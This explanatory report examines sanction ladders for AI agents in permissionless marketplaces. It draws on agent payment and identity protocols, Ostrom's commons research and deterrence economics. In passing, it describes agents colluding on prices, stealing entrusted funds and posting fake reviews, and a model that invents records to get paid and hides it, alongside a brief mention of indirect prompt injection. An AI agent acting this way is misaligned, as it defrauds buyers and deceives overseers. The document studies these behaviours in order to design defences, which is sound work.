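# Graduated sanctions for misbehaving AI agents in open marketplaces

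## What is an open marketplace for AI agents, and what is a sanction ladder?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually one that runs on a language model, that acts on its own. It looks things up, writes and runs code, sends messages and, increasingly, spends money. An open marketplace for AI agents is a market in which agents run by unrelated operators buy, sell and hire one another with little or no prior approval. If they need no approval at all, the market is permissionless. A sanction ladder is a published series of penalties for misconduct in such a market, ranging from something mild, such as a warning, to permanent removal. The penalty increases with the seriousness and number of violations.

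Ordinary online platforms already have most of the tools they need to sanction cheats. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a platform can suspend or exclude a seller, keep the transaction history and ask for a verified payment method or business credentials, which makes it hard for a cheat to return. A permissionless agent market has no gatekeeper to do any of this.

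An operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and can change, stop or restart it. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and task. A market identity is the account, key or registry entry that an agent trades under and that its record belongs to. One operator can run a hundred instances of the same agent under one market identity or a hundred, and a buyer may have no way to tell which.

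Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They sort these economies by whether someone designed them or they grew unplanned, and by permeability, meaning how far events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa. Nobody planned most of these markets, and unless something changes, they expect a vast and permeable agent economy to arise by accident. Permeability is also hard to reduce, because it results from everybody's combined choices and no single actor controls it. Permeability matters for sanctions because fraud among agents in a permeable market costs people real money, unlike fraud in a sealed test market.

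### One purchase, from registration to review

Suppose an agent sells records of which ships called at which ports, and when. It charges a few cents for a single query and perhaps forty dollars for a full file. Most of its records are genuine, but it occasionally delivers fabricated ones. The buyer is another agent, which a commodities trader uses to estimate grain exports.

The seller's operator begins by registering it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard proposed in August 2025, gives agents public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains for their identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and the registries are smart contracts, which are programs that run on it. The operator calls a registration function and receives a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description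 and contact addresses. Nobody vets the file, and a later text of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, includes a warning that cryptography can tie the file to the registered agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

Next the trader's agent has to find the seller. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the buyer gets the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but never sees the seller's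 model, memory, tools or plan.

The two agents then need an agreement for the forty-dollar file. The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) defines a job contract with escrow. The contract holds the client's money until an evaluator approves or rejects the work. The trader's agent, as the client, creates a job with a description, a deadline and a named evaluator, which can be a third party, a program that runs checks, or the client itself. Either side may propose the price.

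Before delivery, the trader's agent moves forty dollars into the escrow contract, typically in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. An escrow would be far too cumbersome for a single query, so agents use x402 instead, a protocol that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. Two developer guides, Cloudflare's *x402* and Base's *x402 payments*, describe the same exchange. The buyer requests a resource, and the server returns payment instructions with the web's old and mostly unused code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer's software then pays, without an account or a subscription. No human approves the individual purchase. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the developer puts an allowance in the agent's wallet and the agent spends it as it works.

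To deliver the file, the seller submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint. After that, only the evaluator can release or refund the money, so the client cannot take the work and pull the payment back. If the deadline passes without a verdict, the client can recover the full sum. These rules protect both sides fairly well against a seller that sends nothing, but they do much less against our data seller, because an evaluator that checks only whether a file in the right format has arrived will release the payment even if the port calls are invented.

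Finally, the trader's agent posts a rating to the reputation registry, where other agents can read it before they buy. Crapis and colleagues recommend counting a completed job as a positive signal for the provider and a rejected job as a negative or neutral one. A sanction ladder in such a market would have to work from records like these.

### How large these markets are

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives the usually cited figures of over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026 and more than 550,000 registered agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a newer and broader analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains by September. On Base alone, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated, the total rose from about 1,500 payments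 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis reported by Grigera Naón.

These numbers need heavy discounting. The settlements Hodge counted total only about $52.7 million, or some 26 cents each, and he concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. Registrations are an even worse guide. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live counter on a little-known data site, showed 1,684,273 ERC-8004 registrations in late October 2026, three times the figure in *AgentValve*. Only 12% of them had a readable agent card. When the site probed 2,040 hosts that supposedly run agents, 270 answered. A registration is a ledger entry that an operator can make without having a working agent.

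More than 87% of the payments in the Chainalysis data were for less than ten cents, which matters for sanctions whatever the true total of the traffic. A five-cent query is too small to justify a hearing, so any penalty at that level has to be either automatic or reserved for patterns across many purchases.

### What goes wrong, and whose doing it is

Non-delivery, where the seller takes the money and sends nothing, is the simplest offence. Escrow handles most cases, while a plain x402 payment leaves the buyer with little recourse. Deceptive offers are harder to catch because the buyer does receive something. Our data seller promises records from real port authorities on its card, but some of the data it sends has no source.

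Fake reviews already appear to be common. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, which flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers as likely participants in coordinated campaigns. It flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. More than 98% of the reviews had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so readers can't tell whether those reviewers bought anything. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold of 90, and posting it cost about 0.25 to 5.5 cents in network fees. Fake reviewing is the most obvious use of a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that others take to be independent.

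Agents can collude even when their operators are separate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, list price-fixing and circular transactions among supposedly independent agents as patterns to look for. They also draw on economics to point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without exchanging messages. A rule against secret agreements would not cover this behavior.

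Agents can also steal funds entrusted to them. A worked example in *ERC-8183* shows how this could happen even with an escrow. A client hires an agent to convert one currency into another and hands over the capital when it funds the job. The agent must deposit the converted money before it can submit the job. But if it never submits, the client gets back only the service fee after the deadline, not the capital. Gatta and colleagues point out that a better reputation attracts more entrusted money, which makes stealing it more profitable.

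Naming the offence does not settle who or what caused it. Suppose the trader's agent receives a file with two hundred invented port calls.

- It may be an error. The seller's data feed changed format, or its language model filled gaps with plausible records, as such models are known to do.
- A third party may have hijacked the agent, by planting instructions in a web page that the agent read while gathering data. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
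- The model may have behaved badly on its own account: with no real records to hand, it made some up to get the job approved and concealed the fact, though nobody had told it to.
- Or the operator intended it, and wrote instructions to pad the file whenever the real records run out.

The buyer receives the same file in every case, and because A2A hides the seller's workings, the transaction record will rarely show which explanation is correct. The explanations still call for different remedies. Deterrence means preventing misconduct by making it unprofitable for whoever decides on it. It suits the padding operator but not the hijacked agent, where at best it pushes the operator to improve security. Containment means limiting the harm an agent can do, whether or not it responds to incentives. Suspending the seller protects the next buyer under all of these explanations.

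### The four rungs, and the hole in the ladder

The idea of starting mildly comes from Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources. A ladder for an agent market usually has four rungs:

1. A warning, which puts the violation on record and costs the offender nothing else.
2. Forfeiture of a bond. A bond is money that the operator deposits in advance; after proven misconduct the market takes some or all of it, which people in the blockchain world call slashing.
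3. A role ban, under which the agent loses one function, such as selling, reviewing or holding client funds, and keeps the others.
4. Exclusion, the removal of the agent from the marketplace for a time or permanently.

Researchers have already proposed most parts of a sanction ladder. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits that go to an insurance pool or to the injured party, registered roles that determine what an agent may do, and the revocation of its credentials. But they think an agent that breaches trust should be blocked quickly rather than given a mild sanction first.

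On the ladder, the data seller gets a warning for its first fabricated file and loses half of its bond for the second. A third would end its right to sell. But after the second penalty, the operator registers a new market identity, opens a new wallet, and starts the same software again, which takes minutes. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists among the basic differences between agents and human traders that an operator can copy an agent's code, knowledge and strategies without loss, and can create or terminate agents instantly. New wallets come into use similarly quickly. In the Chainalysis data for the third quarter of 2026, the median new wallet made a payment 18 minutes after it was first funded, down from 73 days in late 2025. The relaunched seller has all its old skills but no record, so the market treats its next fabricated file as a first offence and only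 issues a warning.

Abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a clean one is called whitewashing. It is the central difficulty for any sanction ladder among agents, because a ladder needs a record of past offences that can be linked to the offender. Blockchain entries are permanent, so the old identity's bad ratings stay in the registry for as long as the chain exists, but nothing links them to the party now selling the data. Gatta and colleagues describe this as a difference between protocol identity and economic identity. ERC-8004 gives the registered agent a lasting identifier, but nothing on the chain ties it to a person or firm who can be held to account. Even when the identity stays the same, a warning that an instance has read and stored does no good once the operator restarts it with an empty memory.

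How badly this damages the ladder depends on what each penalty applies to. An operator can escape warnings, role bans and exclusions by abandoning the market identity they apply to, but a forfeited bond stays lost after the relaunch. The replacement cost is what an operator gives up by switching identities: fees, a new bond, and the earnings forgone while buyers learn to trust the newcomer. Where it is close to zero, the upper rungs deter very little.

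The most direct fix is to attach an agent's record to its owner, because the agent can be relaunched under a new identity. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent entering the market to have a cryptographic identifier bound to its owner's verified legal identity. The data seller's operator would then carry both penalties over to the new agent. However, the market would no longer be permissionless, because a gatekeeper would control entry.

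## Why do communities punish first offences lightly, and when does that work?

Farmers and herders were using mild first penalties centuries ago. They shared what the political scientist Ostrom called common-pool resources, such as pastures, forests, fishing grounds and irrigation water, which many people use and where whatever one person takes is unavailable to everyone else. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) described communities that had sustained such resources for centuries, although many economists expected users to ruin them unless the state took them over or somebody divided them into private property. The book drew eight "design principles" from these communities.

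Ostrom's fifth principle is graduated sanctions. People who break the rules are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, imposed by other users or by officials who answer to those users. Ostrom called her whole list of principles speculative and was not yet willing to argue that any of them was necessary for success.

### Pennies, sake and cows

Two books of fines survive from Castellón, an irrigated plain in eastern Spain where farmers drew canal water in turn. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and other farmers started the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water out of turn or without a right to it. The rest involved wasting water or flooding a road or field. The rules authorised high fines, but the fines people paid were a few pennies at most.

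Ostrom uses these books to work out how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 opportunities a year, or 25,000 in total, and the books record roughly 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. The guards surely missed some, but even if there were four times as many thefts, farmers passed up 97% of their opportunities to steal. Two-thirds of the people who paid a fine in a given year appear in the book only once.

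This calculation is rough because it counts every turn of the rotation as one temptation. It also can't separate the effect of the small fines from that of the guards, who were so active that about a third of the farmers had a run-in with one in a year. Fines depended on how serious the offence was, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's means. Ostrom does not report that they rose for repeat offenders, so Castellón is better evidence for leniency than for escalating penalties for repeat offences.

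Margaret McKean found truly graduated sanctions in the mountain commons of three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The mountain was closed except on set days, and most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled it on horseback in pairs. An occasional intruder could settle the matter by giving the detective some cash and sake, which he could keep. The village kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to get his tools and horse back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, and under the written codes they depended on the offender's past conduct. The most severe sanctions were ostracism and finally banishment, which the villages occasionally used.

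The detectives and villagers also used their judgment. One detective in Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the closed mountain. They needed the poles for their vegetable trellises and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village still fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school.

Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, is an exception. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The fines were substantial, the official who levied them kept half, and Ostrom describes no mild first step. Enforcement took little extra work, though, because someone already had to count each family's cows to determine its share of the summer's cheese.

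### Why a small fine can be enough

A fine of a few pennies can stop even a farmer whose crop is drying out from breaking the rules. Ostrom's explanation starts from what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, but only while they believe that others pay too and that the money is spent as it should be. Nobody wants to be the only one who obeys. Enforcement matters partly because it deters cheats and partly because it reassures everyone else that others are complying.

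Suppose a guard catches a normally honest irrigator with his gate open at the wrong hour. The theft stops, and the irrigator learns that the guards are watching, so his neighbours are probably not getting away with it either. Everybody soon hears about it, and he loses some of his reputation for reliability. A large fine would add little, and it could do harm, because a man who slipped once in a desperate week may come to resent the rules and stop following them. His neighbours also have a selfish reason to be lenient, since they could be in his position next year.

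Repeat offenders are more dangerous than first offenders because they make others doubt that the rules hold at all. Ostrom therefore expects their penalties to increase.

The same reasoning explains why villages sometimes tolerated a lot of cheating and sometimes none. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka was stealing wood from the commons at night, and nearly everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they believed the trouble would pass. The thieves took only what they badly needed, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, also in Japan, a severe drought made breaking the dikes so tempting that the guards could not be trusted, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until it ended. Ostrom had never come across a community in which a single breach made everyone defect forever, although theorists had often modelled cooperation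 that way.

Her account is persuasive, but she infers much of it from how such communities look when they work. It also depends on the offender remembering the penalty, the neighbours hearing of it, and all of them caring what the others will do next season.

### What later studies found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 separate cases. Only 36 of these had enough information to assess the fifth principle, graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 (65%) managed their resource successfully, compared with 4 of the 16 (25%) without them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.019).

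Support for graduated sanctions is one of the weaker results in the review. Cases that fit the principle outnumber those that don't by 2.3 to one, compared with 11.7 to one for the principle that monitors should be users themselves or answer to the users. These ratios suggest that if a marketplace could copy only one thing from these villages, it should be accountable monitors rather than graduated penalties.

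These correlations can also mislead in either direction. Cox and colleagues discuss a statistical study of 95 forest communities in India that found worse forests where villagers had hired guards, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Graduated sanctions could instead look more effective than they are, since a village that gets along well can more easily be patient with offenders. The review also describes three forest communities in Maharashtra that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water and saw little need for penalties.

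A second team, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), recoded 69 of the cases for *Explaining success and failure in the commons* and came away more doubtful about single principles. They used a stricter definition of success, counting a case only if the resource was holding up and its users were free of serious conflict and distrust. They also split the eight principles into eleven parts. Successful communities had 8.7 of the eleven on average and failed ones 4.3, and every community with ten or eleven succeeded. The presence or absence of any one principle explained very little. Information about graduated sanctions was missing in 30% of the cases, and in 60% of the fisheries. So the evidence for the fifth principle rests on a few dozen communities, most of which had several other advantages.

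Graduated sanctions were rare in the written rules of long-lived commons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they help a commons last. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the rules that 24 such commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England wrote down over several centuries. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty, compared with 79% of the English ones. De Moor and colleagues attribute this difference to who made the rules. Dutch and Spanish users largely governed themselves, whereas in England the manorial court set the rules and punished offenders, with the commoners in a lesser role.

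Where Dutch commoners did write ladders, they look quite modern:

- In Exel in 1621, anyone with too many sheep paid 6 stuivers for each extra sheep the first time and double that the second time. The penalty for a third offence was left open.
- In Raalterwoold in 1806, collecting manure without permission cost 2 gulden, then 6, then 12 for every further offence.
- In Coevorden in 1617, putting unbranded animals on the common cost a daalder. An owner who had still not branded them eight days after a reminder paid another daalder, and after a third warning he lost the animals.

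De Moor and colleagues conclude that commoners reserved graduated penalties mainly for immediate threats to the resource. In Coevorden, a quarter of these penalties dealt with just three matters: unbranded horses, dead animals not buried properly, and neglected fences and ditches.

I think this somewhat weakens Ostrom's principle if "graduated" means a written scale of penalties. But rule books list only the fines officials were allowed to charge, and the Castellón fines show that practice could be far gentler. Informal warnings left no trace in the archives. The Spanish rules also often varied the penalty with the circumstances, such as whether the offence took place by day or by night, which comes close to what Ostrom meant by context. And since all 24 commons survived for a long time, we can't tell from the study whether graduated penalties were more or less common in those that collapsed.

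Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who faces which penalty. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, had participants draw on a shared resource and punish one another. The severity of a punishment depended on the offender's history under the graduated system but not under the strict one. The experimenters imposed a system on some groups and let others choose. Graduated sanctions did better in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that people cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen.

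*Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2017) reports contrary evidence from an experiment. Participants decided twice whether to take a gain that could bring a fine, and fines that fell from the first offence to the second deterred them better than fines that rose. The two results can be reconciled because each participant in this experiment faced a fixed schedule of fines alone. With no neighbours to reassure and no shared resource to save, Ostrom's mechanism could not operate, and only the fines could deter people.

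### The deterrence condition, and why a record should matter

The standard theory of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), deals with exactly that price. Let *g* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and *F* the penalty. An offender who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk holds back if

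*p × F ≥ g.*

If the agent that sells port records saves $30 by fabricating a $40 file, and buyers catch one fabrication in ten, the penalty must be at least $300 to make fabrication unprofitable. A warning carries no penalty (*F* = 0), so it never meets this condition by itself. The penny fines in Castellón presumably didn't meet it either when water was short.

A mild penalty can still deter a first offence if a conviction makes later penalties heavier or makes buyers and neighbours more wary. The offender then loses something of value *V* in addition to the penalty *F*, and the condition for deterrence becomes *p × (F + V) ≥ g*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *g* is the gain from the offence. *V* may be most of what a person in a village has, but it may be close to nothing for an agent that can return under a new name.

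The condition does not explain why a second offence should be punished more heavily than the first, since the gain and the harm are the same. Becker's reasoning even suggests a heavy penalty from the start, because raising a fine is cheaper than hiring more guards. Economists have found several reasons to consider an offender's record, which depend on rather different facts.

One reason for leniency is that a first offence may be an accident. In *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses That May Have Been Committed by Accident*, Rubinstein (1979) considered a society that deals with the same person repeatedly and knows how often accidents happen, but can't tell them from deliberate offences. Repeated offences are stronger evidence of intent than a single one, so the society can tolerate any record that bad luck would plausibly produce and punish once the offences exceed that. If everyone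 is patient enough, this deters deliberate offending and almost never punishes the innocent.

Communities also punish first offences lightly because their members differ. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, modelled a community whose monitoring makes mistakes and whose members vary in how strongly they respond to a loss. Mild penalties are enough for the sensitive members, and severe penalties for everybody would mostly add to the suffering of members who are wrongly accused, so a graduated scale does better. Ostrom, however, stresses that the people in her cases differed little in wealth, skills or background. Operators in an open marketplace, who range from hobbyists to large firms, probably fit this model better than her villagers do.

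The third reason is that a record helps the authorities tell what kind of offender they are dealing with. In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (1991), Polinsky and Rubinfeld assume that some people get more out of breaking the rules than others, in ways that society doesn't count as a benefit. The authorities can't observe this directly, but someone who offends again after paying the normal fine is likely to be one of the people who gain more, and a higher fine may be needed to stop them.

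### The case for starting with the harshest penalty

In *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2003) reached the opposite conclusion, that penalties should fall from the first offence to the second. Emons assumed that offenders have limited wealth, so whatever the authorities take for the first offence, they can no longer take for the second. Under that assumption, Emons found that falling penalties deter offences with the least policing.

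A small example shows why. An offender owns 100 dollars and will get two chances to cheat, each worth 10 dollars.

- If the penalties rise from 20 dollars to 80, a first offence pays unless the authorities catch at least half of all offences.
- With 50 dollars each time, they need to catch 20%.
- With 100 dollars for the first offence and nothing for the second, they need to catch only about 11%. The figure is slightly above 10% because an offender who has already lost everything can cheat for free the second time.

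The 80 dollars that the rising scale reserves for a second offence are largely wasted, since an offender whom the first penalty deters never commits a second. This is a problem for anyone designing graduated penalties for AI agents, because a bond is a limited sum. If the bond is all that a market can take, keeping most of it for later offences weakens the penalty for the first.

However, the argument assumes that nobody offends by accident and that nobody accuses the innocent. In *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (2007), Emons himself allowed for accidents and found that penalties should still fall for repeat offences when the gain from an offence is small, but rise when it is large. A mild first penalty makes honesty more attractive, because an honest person will occasionally have to pay it.

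### What false accusations cost

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 sellers each deliver 20 data files a year, and an automatic check examines every file. Of the sellers, 950 are honest and 50 fabricate one file in five. The check catches 80% of the fabricated files and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, a fairly low error rate for a program that has to determine whether a ship really called at a port.

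An honest seller gets through 20 checks unharmed with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%. So 18% of the honest sellers will face at least one false accusation within the year. Here is what happens if the market excludes sellers after their first, second or third failed check:

| Exclusion after | Honest sellers excluded (of 950) | Fabricating sellers excluded (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
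| First failed check | 173 | 49 |
| Second failed check | 16 | 44 |
| Third failed check | 1 | 34 |

Under the harshest rule, nearly four out of five excluded sellers are innocent. Excluding sellers after their second failure instead of their first saves 157 honest sellers a year, but fabricators stay in business a little longer and deliver about fifty more invented files. The harsh rule is justified only if one invented file does at least about three times as much damage as the loss of an honest seller. That seems unlikely for a forty-dollar file of port calls. It could easily be true for an agent that holds other people's money, and a light first penalty would then be a mistake.

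These numbers assume that sellers' conduct is fixed, but errors also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much cheating raises a seller's chance of being punished. If cheats are penalised 30% of the time and honest sellers 10% of the time, cheating raises that chance by only 20 percentage points, and the penalty must be 50% larger to deter as much as it would if honest sellers were never punished. Honest sellers may also decide that the market isn't worth the risk and stay away, which raises the share of fabricators.

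The example also makes an assumption similar to Rubinstein's, that the check errs at random. If it consistently misreads one honest seller's files, perhaps because of an unusual format, a second and third failure add no new evidence, and counting strikes doesn't help that seller.

### A counter for defections

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies Ostrom's fifth principle directly to AI agents. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation where two parties would both benefit from cooperating but each is tempted not to. Two prisoners get one year in jail each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves each prisoner a year whatever the other does, so both defect and serve two years instead of one.

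Harré counts each player's defections, *k*, and adds λ*k* years to a player's sentence each time they defect, where λ (lambda) sets how severe the system is. Once λ*k* is greater than one year, the added penalty outweighs the year that defecting saves, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and *k* counts a player's earlier defections. The first defection then carries no extra penalty, the second adds 0.4 years and the third adds 0.8. The fourth would add 1.2, so the player stops after three. The arithmetic is correct, and the penalties escalate sensibly from what is effectively a warning, but their usefulness in a marketplace depends on how much of this result holds when the assumptions are relaxed.

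The example assumes that the system detects every defection. Weaker detection both lowers the expected penalty and slows the counter. If the system catches only one defection in ten, and adds the penalty only then, the expected penalty is a tenth of λ*k*, so the player doesn't stop until the counter reaches 26. Because the counter rises only once in every ten defections, this takes about 260 defections instead of three.

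It also assumes that every recorded defection was deliberate. An honest agent that fails by accident once in every hundred transactions has five failures on its counter after 500, and the next one will bring two extra years of punishment. Among honest traders, the busiest therefore end up with the worst records. To address this, Harré suggests letting old penalties fade with time. This would help honest agents, but if the counter returns to zero after a clean spell, a patient cheat can defect once per spell without penalty. A counter that measured failures as a share of transactions, in the spirit of Rubinstein's policy, would treat busy traders more fairly.

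Harré expects forward-looking agents, and especially AI systems that plan over long horizons, to avoid building up penalties even when the first violations are punished lightly. He offers no simulation or experiment to test this, and his own example doesn't support it. Against a partner who always cooperates, the first three defections save the agent 1, 0.6 and 0.2 years, or 1.8 in total, and a fourth would lose it 0.2. An agent with perfect foresight therefore defects exactly three times, just like one that never looks beyond the current round. The rising penalties only threaten agents that intend to keep defecting. If anything, foresight would help the agent save its three lightly punished defections for when the most is at stake.

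Foresight would change the result if the other players reacted, for example by refusing to deal with anyone whose counter is above zero. An agent would then lose its future trade, the *V* of the deterrence condition, after its first defection. But the partners' reaction would be the deterrent, and the formula has no term for it. Experiments would have to show whether agents built on language models weigh future penalties this way.

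The penalties in the example also grow without limit, and someone can always collect them. A market can take only what it holds, so Emons's problem returns. The counter in the example also stays with its player permanently, but an operator who can relaunch an agent with the counter at zero gains the 1.8 years again each time.

Harré's wider framework is more realistic on some of these points, since it subtracts the costs of monitoring, enforcement and coordination from the value of any set of rules. He also counts stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices or risks pass a set threshold, as graduated sanctions. This stretches the term, because a circuit breaker stops honest and dishonest traders alike and so contains damage rather than deterring misconduct.

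### What the villages had in common

Ostrom's villages differed enormously in their rules, but they shared a set of circumstances that made mild penalties workable.

Everyone had a lasting identity, and some villages worked to keep it that way. In the Japanese villages, the right to use the commons belonged to households. Each village kept an exact count of them, and a household could not split into several without the village's permission. Otherwise a large family could have registered as three households and claimed three bundles of winter fodder, which is roughly what people now call a Sybil attack.

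Members of these communities had a lot to lose by leaving, and outsiders could not easily join. In Törbel, a stranger who bought land gained no right to the common pasture, and the existing members decided whom to admit. In the Philippines, irrigation associations called *zanjeras* screened prospective members, and some made them sign the by-laws. The by-laws usually allowed the association to suspend or expel a member and confiscate his land, which many landless people in the district would gladly have taken. Much of the deterrent effect of small fines for first offences comes from the threat of a severe penalty like this if offences continue.

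People also expected to keep dealing with each other, because they farmed the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them. This gave them a strong reason to maintain each other's goodwill. An agent that sells a five-cent query to a buyer it will never meet again has no such reason to maintain that buyer's goodwill.

Monitoring took very little effort, often because people could do it during their usual work. The next irrigator in the rotation was already waiting at his gate, where he could see at a glance whether his neighbour's gate was still open, and nobody had a better reason to notice if the neighbour ran over time. In agent markets, payments on a public ledger are easy to watch, but the quality of what the buyer received is much harder to see. To spot an invented port call, for example, somebody has to find the real record.

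Finally, the people who lived under the rules helped make them. In the cases that Cox and colleagues coded, 20 of the 27 communities where users could help change the rules were successful, compared with 6 of the 22 where they could not. The laboratory evidence is less clear, because van Klingeren and Buskens got a mixed result for sanctions that participants had chosen themselves. Electing the people who punish also restrains them. In Valencia, the farmers on each canal elected the official who levied the fines. He had to own and farm land on that canal, and anyone who thought he had acted unfairly could take him before the water court, which met every Thursday.

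## What happens to the ladder when a sanctioned agent can return under a new identity?

An operator whose agent has lost the right to sell can register a new one the same afternoon, whereas a Valencian irrigator who paid a fine had to open the same gate the following week in front of the same neighbours. How much re-registration weakens a sanction ladder depends mostly on what the operator must spend or give up to replace the agent.

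### The ceiling on a penalty

Suppose a marketplace bans the port-data seller from selling, which would cost its operator $2,000 in lost profit. A new market identity costs $50, counting fees and the slow first weeks, so the operator gets one and carries on. Permanent exclusion might cost $10,000 in lost profit, but the operator can escape that for $50 too. A penalty attached to an identity can't cost the operator more than replacing the identity does, so every rung of the ladder meant to cost more than $50 costs only $50.

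Lost goodwill is capped at the same amount, because buyers' distrust of a name only hurts an operator who keeps using it. In the deterrence condition *p × (F + V) ≥ g*, the sum of the penalty *F* and the lost future trade *V* therefore cannot exceed the replacement cost, *R*. Cheating is profitable whenever *p × R* is less than *g*.

Warnings make this worse. Say the marketplace gives *w* free warnings and excludes the seller at the next proven offence. Each offence brings in *g*, and someone proves it with probability *p*. It takes 1/*p* offences on average to produce one proven offence, and (*w* + 1)/*p* to produce an exclusion. The operator then pays *R* and starts again with a clean record. This cycle is profitable as long as

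*R < (w + 1) × g / p.*

Suppose each offence brings in $200 and the marketplace proves half of all offences. If there is no warning, replacing an identity has to cost at least $400 to make cheating unprofitable. One warning raises that minimum to $800. For the data seller, it raises the minimum from $300 to $600. A free first warning protects honest sellers from false accusations, but it doubles the required replacement cost.

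The formula assumes that the cheat keeps the money even after a proven offence. If escrow returns it to the buyer, only undetected offences pay, and the thresholds in the $200 example fall by half. The thresholds also fall if the operator could earn something honestly, because *g* should then count only the extra profit from cheating. Impatience raises the thresholds, because the gains come before the replacement cost.

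*R* includes the earnings an operator loses while buyers learn to trust the new name. A market that cannot trace operators can still raise *R* by making buyers wary of all newcomers, but honest newcomers then lose earnings too.

### What honest newcomers lose

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much newcomers lose when identities are easy to replace. In their model, members of a large population are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

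With permanent names, a mild rule is enough to keep everyone honest: cooperate with everybody except players who broke the rule in the last round. This rule fails when names are free, because a cheat can gain the extra 1, change names and meet trusting partners again. In principle, players could deter this by all refusing to cooperate forever after a single act of cheating, since a new name would then offer no refuge. But one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole population.

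Friedman and Resnick call the arrangement that survives mistakes "paying your dues". Veterans cheat newcomers part of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 today but has a 90% chance of still being around tomorrow, when it has to return as a newcomer. If veterans always cheated newcomers, it would then be worse off by 2 when paired with a veteran (a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1) and by 1 when paired with another newcomer, whom it could have exploited as a veteran. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71. Since cheating another veteran gains only 1, veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds to deter it.

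An honest newcomer loses about 1.05 in the first round this way, but recovers roughly half of it later as a veteran, by collecting from others. Over an average stay of ten rounds, an honest player therefore earns about 9.5 instead of 10. In general, the lifetime loss is 1/(2 − α), which is about half a unit when turnover is low.

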